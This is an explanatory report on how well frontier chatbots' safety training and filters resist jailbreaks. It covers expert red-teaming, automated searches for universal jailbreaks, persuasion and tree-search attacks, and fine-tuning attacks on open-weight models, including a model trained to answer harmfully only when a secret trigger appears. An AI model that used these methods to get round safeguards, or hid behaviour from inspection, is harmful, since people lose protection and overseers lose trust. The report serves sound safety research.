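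OpenAI has described a real case in which testers, not monitoring, supplied the examples. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product or changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers. It used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement. Towards the end, finding a jailbreak that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did similar work on the security of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI fixed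 the flaws it reported within one business day.

The UK reports changed how the filters were trained, but OpenAI doesn't mention using the reports to retrain the chatbot's own refusals. So an attack can shape safety training in the broad sense while leaving the model itself as easy to jailbreak as before.

### The layers around Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The other protections are the model's safety training, controls on who gets access, and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse.

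Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its filters should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They should allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that could be misused, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The filters deliberately block a large fraction of this work, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and that Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users.

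Harmless questions can trigger the filters around Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer. In outside tests described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the filters cut Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th.

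Fixing a jailbreak can cause filters to flag more harmless requests. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The safety margin also makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic treats a bypass that reaches only the margin as minor, and according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that a bypass claimed soon after launch was a real jailbreak.

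OpenAI arranged the layers around GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, somewhat differently:

- **The model** has training to refuse dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks.
- **Activation classifiers** read its internal activations as it writes. If these look dangerous, the reply pauses while a second check decides whether to block it.
- **A topic filter** scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and passes relevant ones to a reasoning model that compares them with written rules.
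- **Account checks** look for patterns across conversations and can lead to a ban. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company admits that legitimate users will also be blocked more often, so this isn't a tenfold gain in accuracy. Those users can retry on a less capable model. On a deliberately difficult test, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases that it should have caught. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing.

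### Dividing the credit

Most published figures describe the model and its filters together. A few tests ran the same attacks with the filters on and off.

| Attacks | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype | 14% (16% with no safety training either) | 2% with the input filter, 0.5% with both |
| Synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 4.4% |
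| Best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 10.0%, then 0% after fixes |

The prototype figures are the most useful because they include a model with no safety training. Training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the filters stopped nearly all the rest. Claude's training stopped a similar share of the synthetic jailbreaks, 14%. Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so such a model would have answered nearly all of them.

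Both sets consist of attempted jailbreaks, many of them based on techniques already known to defeat trained models. Training stops most plain harmful requests without the help of a filter, so these results don't show that it accounts for only an eighth of a chatbot's safety. The prototype's filters also had an advantage, because they were allowed to refuse almost half of all traffic. A later version that refused about 1.74% did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

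The order of the comparison matters as well. Anthropic added training first and filters second, so training got credit only for what it stopped alone. A fair division would also need the filters tested around a model with no safety training. If training lets a share $m$ of attacks through, and the filters miss a share $f$ of those, the overall success rate is

$$m\times f$$

For the synthetic jailbreaks, $m$ was 86% and $f$ about 5%. If better training halved $m$ and $f$ stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from 4.4% to 2.2%, so better training is still useful behind a good filter. But $f$ might rise, because the attacks that still work on a better-trained model may be the ones filters are least able to detect. OpenAI trains its model and its classifiers separately to make them less likely to fail on the same attacks.

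The GPT-5.6 result is very weak evidence about refusals because the test measured how many software-security tasks the model solved. It solved 83.6% without the jailbreak, presumably also with blocking off. If so, the model's training did little to prevent it from doing these tasks even without a jailbreak, and the other safeguards caused the fall to 10% and then to zero.

OpenAI also tested the model without the full safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. In biology, the share of safe replies to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional, so they can't rule out a small gain. Still, they show that a system can become much stricter between two releases with no clear improvement in the model's own resistance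 to jailbreaks.

Part of this is by design. OpenAI's filters block some work that the model's training allows, so that the company can relax the limits for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states that the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version with looser safeguards for trusted partners. If Mythos 5 answers a request that Fable 5 blocks, the difference must therefore come from something outside the weights.

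In Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September 2026, the filters improved while the protection from training became somewhat weaker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the filters caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. But the underlying model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt improved its replies, so they are a third source of protection besides training and filters. The jailbreak finding concerned cybersecurity, so it doesn't offset the model's weaker results in these tests, which covered a wide range of harmful requests.

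The UK institute's 40-fold gap in expert effort is ambiguous for the same reason. Unless the testers also attacked both models with their filters off, it is unclear how much of the gap came from training the models to refuse.

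## How have leading models held up against new attacks since 2024?

Attacks on finished products show whether leading systems have become harder to break with new methods, but not how much of any improvement comes from training and how much from filters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has the longest record of such testing and has evaluated leading models since November 2023. By late 2025, its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested.

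### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts from the UK AI Security Institute test models by posing as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards, and they record how long the search takes. For biological misuse, the expert effort required rose 40-fold from one leading system to another released six months later, between 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well.

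Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but it is still only one working day. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave rough times for two more comparisons.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
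| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold gap or say whether the same company made both. If recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, part of the gap may reflect a difference between companies rather than a change over the six months. Davies also called expert time a pretty rough measure.

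The gap between subjects within a single model is more informative, because the company and model are the same. Safeguards on biology took about 30 times as long to break as those on other subjects because developers had concentrated on a narrow set of biological requests. Filters could easily produce this pattern, since a company can build a monitor for biology alone, but extra refusal training on one subject could produce it too. Biology may also be easier to defend than most subjects, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Even within a defended subject, the testers found some malicious requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

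### Does a more capable model resist better?

When Davies first worked on jailbreaks, people thought that somewhat smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. The institute looked for this effect in data from a public competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how well the model resisted a selection of the competitors' attacks. The relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.097, where

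$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the robustness of model $i$, $\bar y$ is the average robustness across models, and $\hat y_i$ is the robustness that a straight line predicts from the model's GPQA score. An $R^2$ of 1 means the line predicts every model's robustness exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. With an $R^2$ of 0.097, the line's typical error is only about 5% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

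More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the effect was tiny compared with a 40-fold difference in effort. Greater capability can even help the attacker if the filters can't read everything the model can, as Wei and colleagues warned.

The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into developing, testing and deploying its defences. The competition can't confirm this, because its data don't cover effort or spending. The weak correlation between capability and robustness only makes it less likely that capability explains robustness. The 30-fold difference between subjects is better evidence for the institute's view, because the model was equally capable in both tests and only its developer's attention to each subject differed.

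Davies expected attackers to keep improving as well. He said that over two years his team had responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and he thought developers were still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

The institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's models support this for cyberattacks. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after about six hours of work. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the system after each set of reports. According to OpenAI, the experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

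OpenAI let the institute read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and the testers could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information and would presumably need longer, so the times above don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is as easy to break as GPT-5.5.

The jailbreaks were serious, though. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI's defence partly relies on these tasks being long. Suppose that a cyberattack takes $n$ steps, and that each step needs its own jailbreak, which works with probability $p$. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

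$$p^{\,n}$$

An attacker who must complete 50 steps, with a 90% chance of success at each, would finish only about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak at every step. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

Before launch, OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on one chip. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, with similar inside information. OpenAI addressed everything they found, and worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported. These repairs seem to have stopped particular attacks, but the institute still expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

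On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework, which meant that a safety failure could do more harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, and credits new training techniques. That would be a change from the previous release, which without its filters resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the system has flagged as a possible risk.

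The evidence for this varies in strength. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, which can show that old weaknesses remain fixed but reveals little about new ones. It also used new attacks from its latest automated red-teamers, which are a better test, and drew on outside testing. The overview doesn't quantify the gain, so it can't be compared with the institute's figures in hours. OpenAI does report that Astra gave safer answers to unsafe requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, so over-refusal is unlikely to explain the gain.

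### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking several leading systems. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that developers couldn't stop them just by blocking the published wording. The techniques included 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions to the prompt, 17 changes of format and 6 fixed follow-up messages, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

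The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of these five areas. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down separately for each model and area:

1. Try each combination on eight requests, and keep it if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 different requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
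3. Run the rest on all 72 requests. A combination that works on at least 75% of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

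More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, even though the expert hadn't adapted them to any model. The expert's combinations and the random ones worked best in the same areas for both Grok and Gemini, so expertise mostly made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that a random search would also have found.

Timm and colleagues estimated that the cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they could calculate only a minimum cost. They assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than as actual prices.

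Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations also doesn't rule out a large number of them. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance of missing every one would be $(1-0.003)^{1000}$, or about 5%. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-chosen combinations make that many less likely but can't rule out a few.

The tests used only static attacks, because running an adaptive search for every request would have cost too much. The team acknowledged that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore score zero in these tests even though the UK institute's experts, who could study the defences and adapt, found universal jailbreaks in every round. By the time FAR.AI ran its tests, OpenAI had also worked to block the attacks those experts had reported.

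The automated judges also made errors. A human check of 600 responses found that they had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including about a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't have been quite that even, since the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3. But it found none in biology for Grok 4.5, and that result may make the model look somewhat safer than it is. The judges also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

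These errors are far too small to explain the difference between 385 jailbreaks and none. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits the UK institute's view about investment. They also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the leaderboard can't show whether either company improved between releases. It could have shown an improvement in Grok, but Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every area except biology.

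Some developers don't even block attacks that are already public. In FAR.AI's separate stress test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. The leaderboard team used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests and the sample answers for its grading guides.

### Why Fable 5.1 could do worse than Fable 5

A study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) had less reassuring results for Anthropic. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, bad financial advice, cybersecurity and child safety. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the reply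 was harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In the tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt and refines the most promising ones based on the target's responses. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
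|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Success on cybersecurity requests, both attacks | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

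Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and had the worst overall result, mainly because of persuasion. A single rewrite worked on it almost as often as a full search. It did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where the two attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. But in child safety, where Fable 5 had been weakest against the tree search, the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Franco argues that Fable 5 did better against the tree search largely because it replied less often, and an empty reply can't be harmful. The rates for attempts that got a reply support this, but they aren't directly comparable, because each model replied to a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have given empty replies to exactly the prompts that would otherwise have drawn harmful answers. An empty reply still prevents misuse, whether the model or a filter produced it. Empty replies do hurt users with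 harmless requests, but this study didn't measure over-refusal.

A more serious problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, using a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both kinds of attack about equally, whereas the gap was much wider for persuasion. This isn't entirely convincing, because a persuasion attack depends on one well-written prompt, while a tree search can recover from a poor start, so a better writer might help most with persuasion. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain and defends only its direction. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done that.

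Anthropic's own tests give the direction some support. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on single harmful requests, though about as well in longer conversations. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't check, which would make it easier to persuade.

The AI4I and FAR.AI results are consistent. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, and looked for one attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in an area. Franco counted individual successes, so a model can fail on 2.72% of attempts without having a universal jailbreak. Franco's attacks were also written specifically for each request, while FAR.AI inserted each request into a fixed combination. When Franco tried static attacks on Fable 5, they succeeded only 0.04% of the time, which is close to what FAR.AI saw.

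The two studies also differ in the subjects they tested. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their filters. Most of Franco's successes against the two Fable models came from other subjects, and attempts to get harmful answers on cybersecurity very rarely succeeded against either model. Together, the studies suggest that Fable 5 is well defended against known attacks in the most dangerous areas, but that a patient attacker can still get some harmful answers on other subjects.

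Old attacks seem to work less often on newer Claude models. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug-bounty programme for AI, tested jailbreaks from its catalogue on successive models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because 0DIN lost access before it had finished. These results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which have since come out.

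### The withdrawal of Fable 5

0DIN lost access because Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards for trusted partners. Soon after, an attacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and obtained information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the published replies hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

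The company also said this wasn't a real jailbreak. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

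Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that outside and internal testers, including the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would.

By 30 June Anthropic had a fuller account of the order, which it said followed the Amazon researchers' report of a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws. In one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

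The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier to block the reported technique. CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

A reported bypass seems to have triggered the withdrawal, although the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, and the government didn't explain its reasons in its letter. 0DIN instead blamed Pliny's widely shared claim. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, since the company worked with the government and Amazon on the report. Either way, the order is poor evidence about Fable 5's robustness, because the bypass was narrow and what it revealed was available from other models.

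### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic, Amazon and other companies had no common scale for judging how serious the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, developed with industry partners, which rates a cybersecurity jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four scores:

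- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

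By this rule, a bypass that reveals only what Claude Haiku 4.5 could also produce would rate CJS-0. The rule is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would mislead as a measure of robustness, because the rating can fall when competitors' models improve, even if the jailbreak works as well as before. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but only CJS-4 is critical, so jailbreaks that the company would rate as high may still exist.

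What counts as a jailbreak can also change between models. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's filters to let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. By September, Fable 5.1 therefore allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get from Fable 5 in June.

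## Do refusals survive when users can change the model's weights?

Nearly all the attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who has an open-weight model can instead train it to stop refusing. Customers of some closed models can do this to a limited extent through fine-tuning services, where they upload examples and the company retrains a private copy of the model on them.

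Open weights also remove the developer's other defences, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that filters and access rules cannot constrain a model that the attacker runs directly. The attacker can leave the filter out, and there is no account to ban. The developer also cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

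Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattack tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A filter around a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, until an open-weight model can do the same things without a filter.

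### How little retraining it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions that weren't in the training data. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst rating.

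| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content (best run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

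The starting rates differ because each test used a different system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and training Llama on ten took five updates to its weights. The examples didn't have to cover the subjects of the test, so the models had learned to comply in general.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly also matter for people who aren't attacking the model. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students could weaken its refusals without noticing. Careless fine-tuning settings made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless.

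OpenAI already screened customers' training data when the researchers ran these tests, but the screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A GPT-4 judge flagged all of them, so better screening was possible. But it wouldn't have been enough, because the same judge passed the ten examples that taught obedience. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing and expected that it might add safeguards to the service, but they didn't name any it had adopted.

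The researchers also tested whether a company in OpenAI's position could protect a model by mixing its own examples of refusals into every customer's data. When they added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, adding 250 lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Every mixture left the model less safe than it had been before fine-tuning.

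The company could also test each model after training, but an attacker can hide the harmful behavior from the test. The researchers trained one model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret trigger. It answered 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it, so an inspector who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

A developer that has published its weights can't do any of this, because it no longer controls how the model is trained or on what data. An attacker may not even need to train the model, since Arditi and colleagues switched off refusals by erasing a single direction from a model's activations.

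### Training against simulated tampering

If ordinary refusals are this easy to undo, a developer might look for weights that are hard to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It resembles adversarial training, but the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its prompt.

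The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the main experiments this was unlearning. TAR then runs one loop inside another:

1. **Inner loop.** Take the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps on dangerous material, as an attacker would.
2. **Outer loop.** Measure how well the attacked model now handles dangerous text. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would have achieved less.
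3. In the same adjustment, train on harmless text to preserve the model's other abilities.
4. Repeat 750 times, with attacks drawn from different sets of data.

The goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights before the attack and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after it. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is high when the attack has worked, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. Calculating exactly how a change to $\theta$ would carry through all 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

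The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ turned out to matter a lot. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When the researchers tried this, the model learned to make the error explode in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text:

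$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token $v$ the same probability $p_v$. With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give an entropy of about 1.39, and complete certainty gives 0.

Tamirisa and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%. These are the results for biology, with the last column averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks:

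| Model | General knowledge | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The fine-tuning attacks brought back nearly everything that RMU had suppressed and very little of what TAR had suppressed. But TAR lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which is a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with others.

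TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR version of Llama-3, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model. With circuit breakers, which had done well against prompts, the rate was 84.8%, worse than with no extra defence. TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

### The same attack, run five times

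TAR's developers originally claimed that it could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues then attacked the published biology model again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), at first with the original code and settings. TAR's developers later reduced their claim to hundreds of steps.

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on a number called the random seed. Qi and colleagues ran each of three attacks five times with different seeds. In the original results, two had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the score of the model without TAR. The original scores weren't wrong, since they fell within the range of the five runs, but that range was very wide and an attacker can keep the best result.

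Small changes to the attack's settings made it succeed consistently. The researchers had noticed that an attacker's training error rose sharply in the first few steps, and they suspected that this instability protected the model. When they changed the pace of training to avoid it, the error fell smoothly and the model regained the knowledge. If they are right, TAR relied on much the same early obstacle that its developers had tried to avoid by choosing entropy.

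Qi and colleagues also trained the model on biology text outside the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. This text shouldn't have retaught the model anything it had unlearned, but the model's WMDP score largely recovered. The simplest explanation is that the knowledge was still in the weights and TAR had only made it hard to reach. They found the same problem in RepNoise, a defence that trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. Fine-tuning a model defended with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers.

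The original paper had also reported its results in a way that made TAR look stronger. In the first version, the headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, and 20 of the attacks on the biology model used the same data with different settings. Such an average measures how well the defence holds against an attacker who picks settings at random and tries once. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute largely broke the defence, but this is easy to miss in an average.

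Qi and colleagues don't dismiss such defences, which may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to state exactly what a defence is meant to withstand, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Other defences besides TAR also do worse in outsiders' tests than in their developers' tests. *TamperBench* (2026) cites evidence that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Fine-tuning may also be the wrong test. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simple attacks without training raised the success rate against these defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

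### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't be retrained to recall facts it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore removed text related to biological threats before pretraining. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. The filter has two stages:

1. **A list of terms.** A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The filter searches every training document for them and keeps any with fewer than two, which was about 92% of the pretraining text.
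2. **A classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. The team had trained it on about 198,000 examples, some of them labelled by experts, so that it could tell dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every document the list caught, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining text. Even this didn't noticeably reduce the model's general abilities.

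The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they couldn't see the possible answers side by side. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the form of the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the TAR results, too, a score of 45% could come partly from such guessing, but the 60% that Qi and colleagues reached is harder to explain that way.

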